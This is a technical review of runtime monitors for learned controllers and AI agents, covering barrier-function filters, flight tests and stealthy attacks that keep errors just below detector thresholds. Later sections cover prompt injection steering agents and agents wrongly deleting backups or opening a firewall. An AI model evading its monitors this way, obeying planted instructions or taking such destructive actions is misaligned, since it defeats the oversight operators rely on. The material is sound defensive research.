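*h* = √(2*bd*) − *v*.

This is the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop in time, minus its actual speed. With α(*h*) = *h* (measured per second) and no delay, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

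*u* ≤ *h* − *bv* / √(2*bd*).

The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second if the learned controller asks for 2 m/s².

| Distance to boundary | *h* (m/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 72 m | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 60.5 m | 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The filter intervenes earlier than a switch would, but gently at first, and brakes fully only at the last safe point. A larger α would make the filter intervene later and correct the learned controller more sharply.

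The optimisation is small enough to run many times a second, and when there is only one condition, a direct formula gives the solution. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses such a formula in simulation and shows how a filter can satisfy its mathematical condition and still fail. The first version of *h* depended on the aircraft's position and velocity but not its roll angle, so the filter could change speed and pitch but could not bank the aircraft into a turn. At a vertical geofence, an invisible boundary that the aircraft must not cross, the filter slowed the aircraft to a stop in mid-air.

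No rule in the specification forbade this, and the simplified model of motion had no minimum speed. Molnar and colleagues corrected the problem with a more elaborate *h* that included turning. Their formula also does not limit the commands. Engineers can cap the commands at what the aircraft can do, but then the safety guarantee no longer holds. The vehicle example avoids this problem only because the required braking never exceeds 4 m/s² while *h* is zero or more.

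### An industry standard for the parts

The standards organisation ASTM turned runtime assurance into a general design for aircraft, first in 2017 and then in a revision numbered F3269-21. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the untrusted part the "complex function". It may be a neural network, an off-the-shelf autopilot or even a human pilot. Four trusted components surround it:

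| ASTM's component | What it does | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Removes or marks invalid data and checks that the rest is consistent | Checks the measured speed and distance |
| Safety monitor | Decides which function should be in control | Compares the distance with 59.1 m |
| Switch | Passes on one output | Connects the brakes to the backup |
| Recovery function | Supplies a safe output | Brakes at 4 m/s² |

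The input manager checks data in much the same way as an avionics monitor. ASTM's examples include range checks, voting between redundant sensors, and detecting parity errors and messages that arrive at the wrong rate. Runtime assurance still needs these older checks because the safety monitor can only evaluate the state that the input manager gives it.

The standard distinguishes "predefined bounds" from a "trigger threshold". The system must never cross the predefined bounds, like the boundary in the vehicle example. The trigger threshold lies inside them and is where the recovery function takes over. The recovery region lies between the two, and a system may stay there safely for a long time if the recovery function can hold it there but not bring it back inside the threshold. If the system crosses the predefined bounds, runtime assurance has failed, even if nobody is hurt.

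ASTM also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. If *D*ᵣ is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function is safe, and *D*ₘ the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, the coverage is

*D* = *D*ᵣ ∩ *D*ₘ.

For example, a drone may be able to detect a geofence violation by day or night, but have an emergency landing system that relies on a camera and works only in daylight. Runtime assurance then covers the drone only in daylight, and the designer must ensure that the drone does not operate under it at night.

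ASTM requires designers to account for every delay and prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands. It only recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth and achieving an acceptable false-alarm rate, although these are among the hardest design problems. It leaves the acceptable rate to the specification of the particular aircraft. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

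### Flight tests on a fighter jet

The most demanding published test of a barrier-function monitor took place on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. Singletary and colleagues tested their Guardrails system on five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe these were the first flights to use control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew the aircraft, and the tests did not include a learned controller.

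Guardrails repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It takes the smallest safety margin found in that simulation, here called *m*, and blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*ₚ + λ*u*ᵦ, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, *m*)).

When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has complete control. The designers choose β, which sets how early the blending starts. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply 5% of the command at a margin of 300 feet and 37% at 100 feet.

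Unlike the smallest-correction filter, this approach involves no optimisation. The filter would have to calculate how the simulated margin responds to a small change in each part of the aircraft's state, and that calculation grows quickly with the complexity of the aircraft model.

The pilot deliberately tried to break each limit:

- **Load factor.** The limits were 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for much more than 4 g. Guardrails simply cut the command off at the limit, but the measured load still exceeded it by a fraction of a g.
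- **Altitude.** The floor was at 18,700 feet and the ceiling at 22,700. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control.
- **Geofence.** Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards it, and λ stayed near 1 as the system cancelled those commands.
- **Combined limits.** In the longest test, the pilot attacked a geofence, an altitude floor and the load limits repeatedly for 10 minutes. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and above the floor, again with small excesses in load.

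Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the load exceeded 4 g, which would be a failure under ASTM's definition if 4 g were a predefined bound rather than a target. The load went over because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Adding a margin to the commanded limit would fix this.

The model was very simple for a fighter, treating the aircraft as a single point, ignoring the wind and assuming a zero angle of attack. It also left out control of airspeed, and during some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Without these additions, Guardrails enforces the limits in its specification but does not protect against every danger its own manoeuvres may create.

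Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the pilot steered towards them and the backup steered away. The guardrails also began to intervene fairly far above the floor. A different β could reduce either problem, but the team did not want to give the pilot less control near the limits.

These results are relevant to learned controllers because the proof behind the blending does not depend on who or what issues the commands. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed a limit is also a hard test. But a pilot moves the stick fairly smoothly, while a neural network may change its command sharply 50 times a second. A separate test is needed to show how well the aircraft's actuators and the simplified model handle such changes.

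### Tests with learned controllers

Molnar and colleagues had a neural network fly the VISTA, but only in simulation. They used a detailed model of the aircraft based on flight-test data and a network trained with reinforcement learning to hold altitude, heading and speed. When another aircraft approached on a collision course, the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid it. The simulator was set to stop if the aircraft exceeded other limits, such as its maximum angle of attack. The filter did not enforce those limits, so the researchers tuned it until the aircraft stayed within them. The result shows that a filter designed on a simple model can work on a more realistic one, at least in a single encounter.

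Hobbs and colleagues had planned the corresponding flight test in 2022. In "Have Leash", a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while a filter prevented collisions and enforced a geofence. The aircraft would be the VISTA or a modified Learjet. The filter would have two backups. A separate system would disconnect the experiment if it left a restricted range of conditions, and a safety pilot could take over at any time.

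Neural networks have flown small drones under a barrier-function filter. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used quadrotors in an indoor cage to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. The network had two hidden layers of 256 nodes and was trained over 5 million steps to view 99 points on the target while saving fuel. Its training included none of the safety rules.

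The filter had six conditions. The collision condition had the same form as the vehicle's, so the spacecraft could approach only at speeds from which it could stop before reaching a distance of 10 metres. At 20 metres this would have allowed about 1.25 metres per second, but another condition, meant to provide extra caution, limited the speed there to about 0.24. The filter often intervened to enforce speed limits. With the filter, the spacecraft stayed within its rules and used less fuel, but it no longer inspected every point.

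In these first tests, the network and the filter worked from a simulated spacecraft, and the quadrotor only followed its path. The team then fed the quadrotor's measured position and speed back to the network and filter. In one of these later tests, a conventional controller deliberately steered towards the target. The filter kept the spacecraft near the 10-metre limit but did not stop it from crossing. The proof assumed exact measurements and a vehicle that behaved like the model, and neither assumption held for the real quadrotor. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using a more robust barrier function that allows for such disturbances.

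When the neural network used real measurements, the drone also drifted towards the wall of the cage. The filter did not respond, because its specification described a spacecraft and contained no wall. A second monitor, based on how quadrotors fly, kept the drone from hitting the wall.

Other tests have covered parts of the problem. In 2022, a research team flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. In a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, which steers an aircraft on the ground, the Assured Autonomy project gave the learned component a simulated defect, and the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. In NASA's small-drone tests (Ancel et al., 2024), the monitor was outside an untrusted autopilot, and either the software or a pilot could start the emergency response.

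The earliest flights with neural networks relied on pilots for safety. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a neural network that learned during flight how the real aircraft differed from its model. A safety pilot was the backup for any bad behaviour. NASA also flew an adaptive network between 2006 and 2008, with a pilot on board. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the project revealed unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

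*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites a recent study of neural network control under runtime assurance and another on how long the network and its monitor take to run on space-qualified processors. This running time matters because it is part of the delay *τ*.

### What has to happen after an alarm

When a bus monitor blocks a suspicious message, the receiver can usually wait for the next one. If attitude readings are sent every 20 milliseconds and one is lost, the previous reading is only slightly out of date. The A330's flight computers could use a stored angle-of-attack value for 1.2 seconds. In a network with a guardian, it is often safest for a faulty unit to go silent, because the other units can carry on without it.

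If a monitor discards a control command, the motors keep following the previous command or fall back on a default, and either affects the flight. Suppose a quadrotor's last command was to rotate at 200 degrees per second. If the drone holds that command for another 20 milliseconds, it turns 4 degrees further, which is probably harmless. After half a second, it has turned 100 degrees and may be falling sideways.

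ASTM's requirements reflect this difference. The input manager may drop invalid data, but the switch must always have exactly one source of output. The recovery function's output must be available when the monitor selects it, so the recovery function has to be running, or able to start at once, throughout the flight.

A false alarm can also do more harm than a lost message. Under runtime assurance, it overrides the aircraft's main controller. A vehicle that brakes unnecessarily loses a few seconds, but the German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe, ends the flight if the drone violates its geofence, so a false alarm could lead to the loss of the aircraft. The A330's pitch-downs show that a trusted function can also injure people when it wrongly overrides the pilot.

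### Cautious monitors and missing backups

A monitor that assumes worst-case behaviour will sometimes take over from a controller that would have stayed safe. Suppose the learned controller in the vehicle example would have started to brake 55 metres from the boundary. The vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, so it would have stopped with 5 metres to spare. The monitor cannot predict this, so it switches at 59.1 metres. This is a false alarm, even though the monitor followed its specification exactly.

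Improving the monitor and the backup can reduce such alarms without changing the network. If the delay fell from 0.3 seconds to 0.1, the switching distance would fall to 53.0 metres and the learned controller could brake without being interrupted. A slower backup increases this distance. A human who needs two seconds to react would have to take control 116 metres from the boundary. Safety pilots are useful in tests partly because test flights leave a large margin for error.

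The set of recoverable states also depends on which backup the engineers choose. Guardrails' level turn has a radius of

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ),

where *V* is the speed, *g* is gravity and φ the bank angle. At 150 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 1,300 metres, so turning around takes a space about 2.6 kilometres wide. In a narrower valley this backup would hit a mountainside, even if a steep climb would be safe. A second backup that climbs would make some of those states recoverable. ASTM allows several recovery functions for this reason, provided that the monitor has a rule for choosing among them.

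Some tasks may have no suitable backup. A drone with charge in its battery can often hover, and a rover can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and an inverted pendulum has to keep balancing. If no available backup is safe in some condition, Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer must either develop a new one or forbid operation in that condition.

Forbidding operation may rule out the task that justified using a learned controller. NASA's adaptive network, for example, was meant to help control an aircraft with a failed control surface or structural damage. A simple backup designed for the intact aircraft may not be able to fly the damaged one. If it can't, the monitor may correctly detect that the network is losing control but have no better controller to switch to.

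## What errors and attacks pass a monitor whose rules are all obeyed?

A monitor can apply every rule correctly and still miss a failure. The specification may permit an output that is wrong for the task. An attack or a fault may produce errors that are each too small to raise an alarm. Or the monitor's inputs may be false, so that it applies the rules to a state the system is not in.

### Permitted outputs that are wrong for the task

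Suppose a drone with a learned controller has to photograph a radio mast but photographs the neighbouring mast instead. No check fails, because the drone stays above its altitude floor, inside its geofence and in a recoverable state for the whole flight, and the specification has no rule about which mast to photograph.

Checks on a program's identity and permissions also let errors and attacks through. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) points out that a command can be authorised because of who issued it and still be wrong for the situation. A compromised program that keeps its permissions can issue authorised commands indefinitely, and an uncompromised program can still make mistakes.

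Rules that depend on the state and the mission catch some of the errors and attacks that more general rules miss. If the drone may take photographs only within 30 metres of its assigned mast, the monitor will probably reject the first photograph of the wrong mast. But someone has to write such a rule for every task, and it covers only the mistakes they thought of. Tighter rules also cause more false alarms, for example when a crane forces the drone to work from 40 metres away.

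Some mistakes are hard to express as rules. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts runtime monitors that enforce formal limits on a system's state with its own method, which assesses changes to cloud infrastructure proposed by an AI agent. These changes may be semantically wrong. The paper describes its assurance about their meaning as probabilistic, whereas checking that an aircraft is above a minimum altitude gives a definite answer.

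### Errors kept below the alarm level

Many monitors predict a measurement and raise an alarm if the residual at check *k*, *r*ₖ, is too large. A monitor that looks at one residual at a time cannot distinguish a small error that lasts an hour from ordinary noise. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds a memory:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*), with *S*₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when the total *S*ₖ exceeds a threshold, and then resets it to zero. The allowance *b* is meant to cancel what normal noise adds, so that the total stays low while the system is healthy.

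The allowance also lets some errors and attacks go undetected. If the size of the residual is exactly *b* at every check, then *S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *b* − *b* = *S*ₖ₋₁, so the total stays at its starting value of zero and never crosses a threshold above zero. If the residual were 0.01 larger, the total would grow by 0.01 per check and cross a threshold of 1 after about 100 checks.

For example, an unmanned aircraft flying at 20 metres per second tries to fly straight by keeping its measured turn rate at zero. Its gyroscope reads 0.1 degrees per second too low, so the aircraft is really turning at that rate. The monitor predicts the turn rate from the bank angle and compares the prediction with the gyroscope. If *b* is 0.1 degrees per second, there is no alarm. If nothing else corrects the heading, the aircraft will have turned

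0.1 × 600 = 60 degrees

after ten minutes and will be 5.7 kilometres to one side of its course. The turn needs a bank of only about 0.2 degrees, which few people would notice.

A learned controller could cause the same drift without an attacker if training gave it a slight tendency to turn left and the monitor compared its turn rate with the planned one. Noise makes such an accidental bias somewhat easier to detect. If the noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, the average size of a healthy residual is 0.08, just below the allowance. A constant bias of 0.1 raises that average to about 0.117, and the total grows until it triggers an alarm.

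Holding the residual at exactly *b* therefore requires cancelling the noise as well. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) assumes an attacker who can do this because they see the true measurements and know the monitor's model. This worst case gives designers an upper limit on the damage.

### Choosing the allowance

A smaller allowance leaves less room for a hidden error but makes false alarms harder to avoid. The table continues the example, assuming that the noise is normally distributed and independent from one check to the next.

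| Allowance *b* (degrees per second) | Increase in threshold that makes false alarms ten times rarer | Turn that can stay hidden for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.45 | 54° |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 60° |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 90° |

If the allowance is below 0.08, the total climbs even when nothing is wrong, and raising the threshold only delays the false alarm. Murguia and Ruths give the general rule for several sensors. They square the residuals and scale them by their normal variation, so that the average when nothing is wrong equals the number of sensors. The allowance must be larger than that number. They then calculate the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate the operator wants.

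A higher threshold delays the alarm for larger faults. In the example, a residual of 0.3 adds 0.2 to the total at every check, so raising the threshold by 0.25 delays the alarm by only a check or two. If noise were the only concern, designers could choose a small allowance and a high threshold. Model error is harder to handle, because a gust or a badly estimated wing shape can produce a residual that lasts for many seconds and does not average out. The allowance has to cover that residual too.

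For a flight of known length, the chance of any false alarm before landing may be more useful than a false-alarm rate. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives an upper bound on this chance for a cumulative-sum monitor. The bound holds only for a fixed period and weakens as the period gets longer.

### Measuring damage from attacks that nobody detects

An attacker who knows a monitor's threshold and always stays below it is never detected, so the usual score, a count of detected attacks, can't measure how much harm that attacker can do. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed scoring a monitor by the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time and by the average time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one limits the attacker to a smaller deviation.

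They applied this score to a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's level sensor readings to make the tank overflow. A test on single residuals could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative-sum test prevented spills with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That figure is based on roughly three false alarms, because the attack-free run lasted only eight hours. The cumulative-sum test also did better on data from a working water utility and in simulations of a power grid.

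Better models also helped. In another part of the plant, water with a pH below 5 would damage the filters. An attacker could lower the pH that far undetected in under three minutes when the monitor used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. Neither model could prevent the damage indefinitely, but the extra time gives operators a better chance of noticing the attack in some other way.

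Whether the damage has a limit depends on the system. Suppose an attacker can add 1 unit of error at every step without triggering an alarm. If the existing error shrinks by a tenth at each step, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If the existing error stays constant on its own, as with the uncorrected heading, the total increases by 1 unit per step for as long as the attack lasts. If the existing error grows on its own, as in an unstable system, the damage accelerates. Murguia and Ruths prove the general result and calculate the limit where one exists.

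An attacker can also adapt to the operator's tolerance for false alarms. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025), the attacker chooses a steady drift, and the most damaging drift shrinks with the square root of the false-alarm rate the operator allows. If the operator requires false alarms to be 100 times rarer, the attacker does best with a drift ten times smaller, which stays hidden for longer.

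### Limiting the accumulated error

The cumulative-sum test above discards the sign of each residual. The sign is useful because noise pushes the reading up about as often as down, whereas the false gyroscope always errs in the same direction. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists a two-sided version that treats positive and negative residuals separately. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that the residuals look random, which stops an attacker from keeping them all positive or all negative. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) also uses the residuals' signs.

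A monitor can also limit the accumulated deviation. If it runs ten times per second and adds up the signed residuals over ten minutes, independent noise contributes a heading error of only about 0.8 degrees, while the hidden bias contributes 60 degrees. A limit of 5 degrees would raise an alarm after about 50 seconds. But a calibration error of just 0.01 degrees per second would also exceed the limit, after a little over eight minutes. A compass avoids this problem because it measures the heading itself, so its error does not grow with time.

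The controller can remove some errors that the monitor does not detect. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which an attacker secretly altered the commands to a generator. With a controller that responded only to the current error, the grid's frequency stayed wrong. With integral control, which also responds to the sum of past errors, the frequency returned to normal, though the temporary deviation could still be large enough to damage equipment. Integral control did not reduce the lasting effect of false sensor readings, because the controller was correcting towards the wrong value.

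None of these tests helps against an attacker who knows the system exactly and controls all of its sensors and actuators. The attacker can move the system wherever they like while reporting the measurements the model predicts. The residual then contains only normal noise, and Anand and colleagues describe such an attack as provably undetectable.

### When the monitor's own inputs are false

Runtime assurance depends on the monitor having an accurate estimate of the state. In the earlier braking example, the monitor switches to the backup when the boundary is 59.1 metres away. If the position sensor overstates that distance by 20 metres, the monitor switches when the true distance is 39.1 metres. The vehicle can then run 20 metres past the boundary, even though the formula, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed.

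If the learned controller uses the same position sensor, it gets no signal to slow down either. One false reading has then disabled both the controller and the check on it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Running a second program on a separate processor does not prevent this. In the 2008 A330 upset, for example, both channels of a flight computer acted on the same false angle.

Sensors that depend on outside signals are especially vulnerable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) notes that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a drone can accept a false signal as genuine.

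Authenticating messages helps with part of the problem, because the recipient can then reject data from an impostor on the bus, even if the data arrives exactly on schedule. But if a genuine GPS receiver calculates a false position, authentication only proves that the position came from that receiver. Al-Eryani gives an example without forgery, in which a phone truthfully reports poor reception that its owner caused on purpose, and every cryptographic check passes.

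### How many false measurements can a monitor tolerate?

Al-Eryani worked out when a runtime-assurance monitor can still determine the system's state even if some of its measurements are false. The system is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. The monitor hands control to a trusted backup if any cell comes too close to overload. Some of its measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot forge.

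A monitor may leave the learned controller in charge until the state crosses a trigger limit. If an attacker controls up to *q* measurement channels, such a monitor can guarantee safety only if the state can still be calculated from the remaining channels after any 2*q* are removed. Without measurement noise, this condition is also sufficient.

An example with altimeters shows why the condition involves removing 2*q* sensors rather than *q*. Suppose a drone must stay above 10 metres and has two altimeters, one of which may give false readings. If they read 12 and 8 metres, either could be correct, so the monitor cannot determine whether the drone is safe. Adding a third altimeter solves this because the two correct ones agree. Any two of the three can be removed and the remaining one still measures the altitude, which is the condition for *q* = 1. The phone network needs fewer than three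 sensors per cell because load spreads between neighbouring cells and measurements of one cell over time also carry information about the others.

The simulated network had six cells, six phone-based channels and two trusted counters, and could tolerate one false channel. Two changes raised the number:

- **A narrower question.** The monitor does not need the complete state, only the part that determines safety. When the safety rule concerned a single cell, the network could tolerate two false channels. When it concerned the total load, it could tolerate three.
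- **More trusted measurements.** With a third trusted counter, the monitor could calculate the whole state from the trusted counters alone. All six phone-based channels could then be false at once.

If the condition fails, at least two states fit the measurements, one safe and one unsafe. In the simulation, where overload was defined as a load deviation of 1, a monitor that assumed the safe state never switched to the backup during a 30-step attack, and the true deviation reached 52.9. A more cautious monitor, which switched if any state that fitted the measurements was beyond the trigger limit, kept the peak at 0.58. But an attacker can force the network onto its backup at any time by making an unsafe state look possible.

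The result means that when a controller and monitor share sensors, a second algorithm adds no protection against false measurements unless it uses a new measurement. Comparing several learned agents has the same weakness if they all rely on data the attacker can influence. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five agents on how well their reports agreed. All five accurately reported the data they received, and no score fell below 0.48, yet the system left its safe region. In a separate test, one agent was simply wrong, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

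The simulated attack may be harder in practice, because it assumes the attacker knows the network's behaviour exactly. When the attacker's model had an error of 1%, the false data became detectable in 92% of trials. The counts of tolerable channels come from one small, simplified network, and Al-Eryani presents only the mechanism as a general finding.

A team led by Caltech researchers built a similar defence for drones. The filter in *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that up to a chosen number of sensors are false, without knowing which. It works as follows:

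1. It goes through every combination of sensors that could be honest.
2. For each combination whose recent readings are consistent with the drone's motion, it calculates where the drone could be.
3. It chooses the command closest to the controller's that would be safe in all of those places.

In flight tests with two copies of each position and velocity measurement, the filter kept a drone inside its geofence during a sensor attack that led to unsafe behaviour without the filter. When no command is safe for every place the drone might be, the drone receives a command to stop, which is reasonable for a quadrotor but impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the safety proof to systems with more complicated motion.

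### What a monitor gives up by using learned perception

A simple, independent monitor has less information than the learned system, so it has to be more cautious. In Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, the learned system detects obstacles and drives the car. A separate, conventional program looks for obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The designers have proved that this program detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the program brakes the car to a stop. But the program does not know where the lanes are, so it may also stop the car for an object beside the road.

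*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted program use the learned system's lane detection. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. The trusted program can also report a missed obstacle to the learned planner, which can then propose a new route before braking becomes necessary.

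In simulation, the researchers made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The learned system on its own completed all ten runs, Perception Simplex completed one, and the new design completed seven. None of the three had a collision, but the obstacle was not in the car's way, so the researchers tested safety with a missed obstacle in the car's own lane. The learned system crashed in every run of that test, while both designs stopped every time. In a separate simulator, sending the missed obstacle back to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

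The new design is safe against missed obstacles as long as lane detection is correct. If both are wrong, the trusted program may ignore an obstacle that the car is about to hit. Bansal and colleagues express the added risk with three probabilities. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle error does so when nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the trusted program. When both errors are present, the probability of failure is

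- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with the learned system alone.

Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but whether it is depends on the values. If *f*₁ is 0.1, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, the three results are 0.10, about 0.51 and 0.91. The new design is about five times as likely to fail as the old one in this situation, although neither is claimed to be safe in it.

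How often both errors happen together matters just as much. The proof treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in the experiment, both came from the same neural network and used the same camera and lidar. Low sun could plausibly cause both errors at once. The researchers assumed correct lanes and working sensors throughout, so the tests did not cover this case. The trusted program reads the same lidar as the network, so a lidar fault could disable it too. Giving that program its own radar would remove this common cause but add another sensor to buy, calibrate and maintain.

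## Can outputs that follow no schedule, such as an AI agent's actions, be monitored against a specification?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing one action after another. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command or send a message. The agent reads the result of each call before it chooses the next.

A learned flight controller issues a fixed-length command every cycle, whereas an AI agent may take five steps or five hundred, pause for a second or an hour, and reach the same goal by many routes. A monitor therefore has almost no expected timing to check a tool call against, and a missing call is weak evidence of a fault because the agent may have had no reason to make it.

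An engineer can still write rules of several kinds:

- **Tools.** The agent may read the server's logs but may not create user accounts.
- **Arguments.** It may edit files only in the configuration folder.
- **Order.** It must make a backup before it changes anything.
- **Budgets.** It may make at most three changes per task.

These rules reach the third of the four levels of specification, the permitted set. Few tasks have a reference output, because an agent can usually do one acceptably in many ways.

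The order of an agent's calls matters because a run can be harmful even if no single call is. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a damaging sequence of ordinary calls. Checking only the final result can also miss skipped steps. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent gives the same answer whether or not it performs the required retrieval steps.

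To enforce a budget, a monitor must be able to count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that simple temporal logic can require an alarm within a set number of steps but cannot directly limit an error rate over a moving window. The survey also describes TemporalGuard, which turns each message in a conversation into true-or-false statements and then applies rules about their order. The conversion is probably the weak point, because free text has no labelled field for facts such as whether a user has asked for medical advice.

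### A server change as a state machine

Suppose an agent may change a server's configuration only if it has made a backup and received an approval since the last change. A monitor between the agent and the server can enforce this with four states:

| Current state | After a backup | After an approval | If the agent requests a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Backup only | Approval only | Block |
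| Backup only | Backup only | Ready | Block |
| Approval only | Ready | Approval only | Block |
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Allow, then return to Neither |

All other calls leave the state as it was. The monitor starts in "Neither" and accepts this trace:

1. Read the logs (Neither).
2. Make a backup (Backup only).
3. Run a test (Backup only).
4. Receive an approval (Ready).
5. Change the configuration (Neither).

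The monitor would still have allowed the change if the agent had asked for approval first or read the logs fifty times. It accepts infinitely many traces but stores only its current state, which is one of four.

Suppose the agent makes a backup, receives an approval, changes the configuration and then changes it again. The monitor blocks the second change because the backup and approval both came before the first. The two calls may be identical, so a check that looks at each call alone would have to accept both or reject both.

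The machine must also store some values. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a longer timeout and then use that approval to change the firewall. The monitor can prevent this by storing the exact change the person approved and comparing it with the one the agent requests.

Even then, a trace that the specification allows can include a harmful action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes an agent that has to fix a database connection timeout, wrongly identifies the firewall as the cause, and opens the database to the whole internet. If the agent first makes a backup and a tired administrator approves the exact change, the trace goes through the states Backup only, Ready and Neither, as in a correct run. The approval may not be much of a safeguard, because users approve about 93% of permission requests, according to a figure from the AI company Anthropic cited in Machine Heart's *Can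 Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

The paper's other example shows a gap in the state machine itself. An agent that needs disk space finds a folder of "active" backups, takes "active" to mean that they are still being made, and deletes the only restore points. If the agent did this between the approval and the change, the monitor would stay in "Ready", because that state records that a backup happened, not that it still exists. An engineer could add a rule that deleting a backup takes the monitor out of "Ready", but would have to think of the possibility first.

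### The origin in intrusion detection

Security researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s with Unix programs that ran with full administrator rights. Attackers kept finding flaws in these programs. Misuse detectors, which look for signs of known attacks, could detect an intrusion only if someone already knew the flaw it exploited. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, proposed writing down what each program should do and comparing that description with the operating system's record of its actions. For example, a program for changing passwords has to write to the password file but has no reason to open a user's mail. If it does open mail, a monitor can detect the violation even if nobody knows which flaw the attacker used.

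Ko's prototype detected several known attacks immediately. Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt developed the approach in a 1997 paper on monitoring security-critical programs in distributed systems, where an attack may depend on how several programs interact.

A specification can also permit legitimate actions that are rare. The monitor that Stan and colleagues trained on recorded bus traffic would raise a false alarm over a valid message missing from the recording, but a rule-writer can allow such a message in advance. Specification-based monitoring suited Unix programs because each had a narrow job that rarely changed. An agent may get a new job with every request, so a fixed specification has to be either general enough to cover all of them or specific to one task.

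### Rules for single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule for a household robot is triggered by the action "pour". It allows the action if the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the robot if the target is anything else, such as a laptop.

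The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Besides stopping the agent, it can ask the user, carry out a prepared action or tell the language model to reconsider. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

With hand-written rules, a simulated robot completed none of the dangerous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it completed 79% of the dangerous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules reduced its success on safe tasks only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. The result shows that the language can express known risks, but it is weak evidence about risks that nobody has described.

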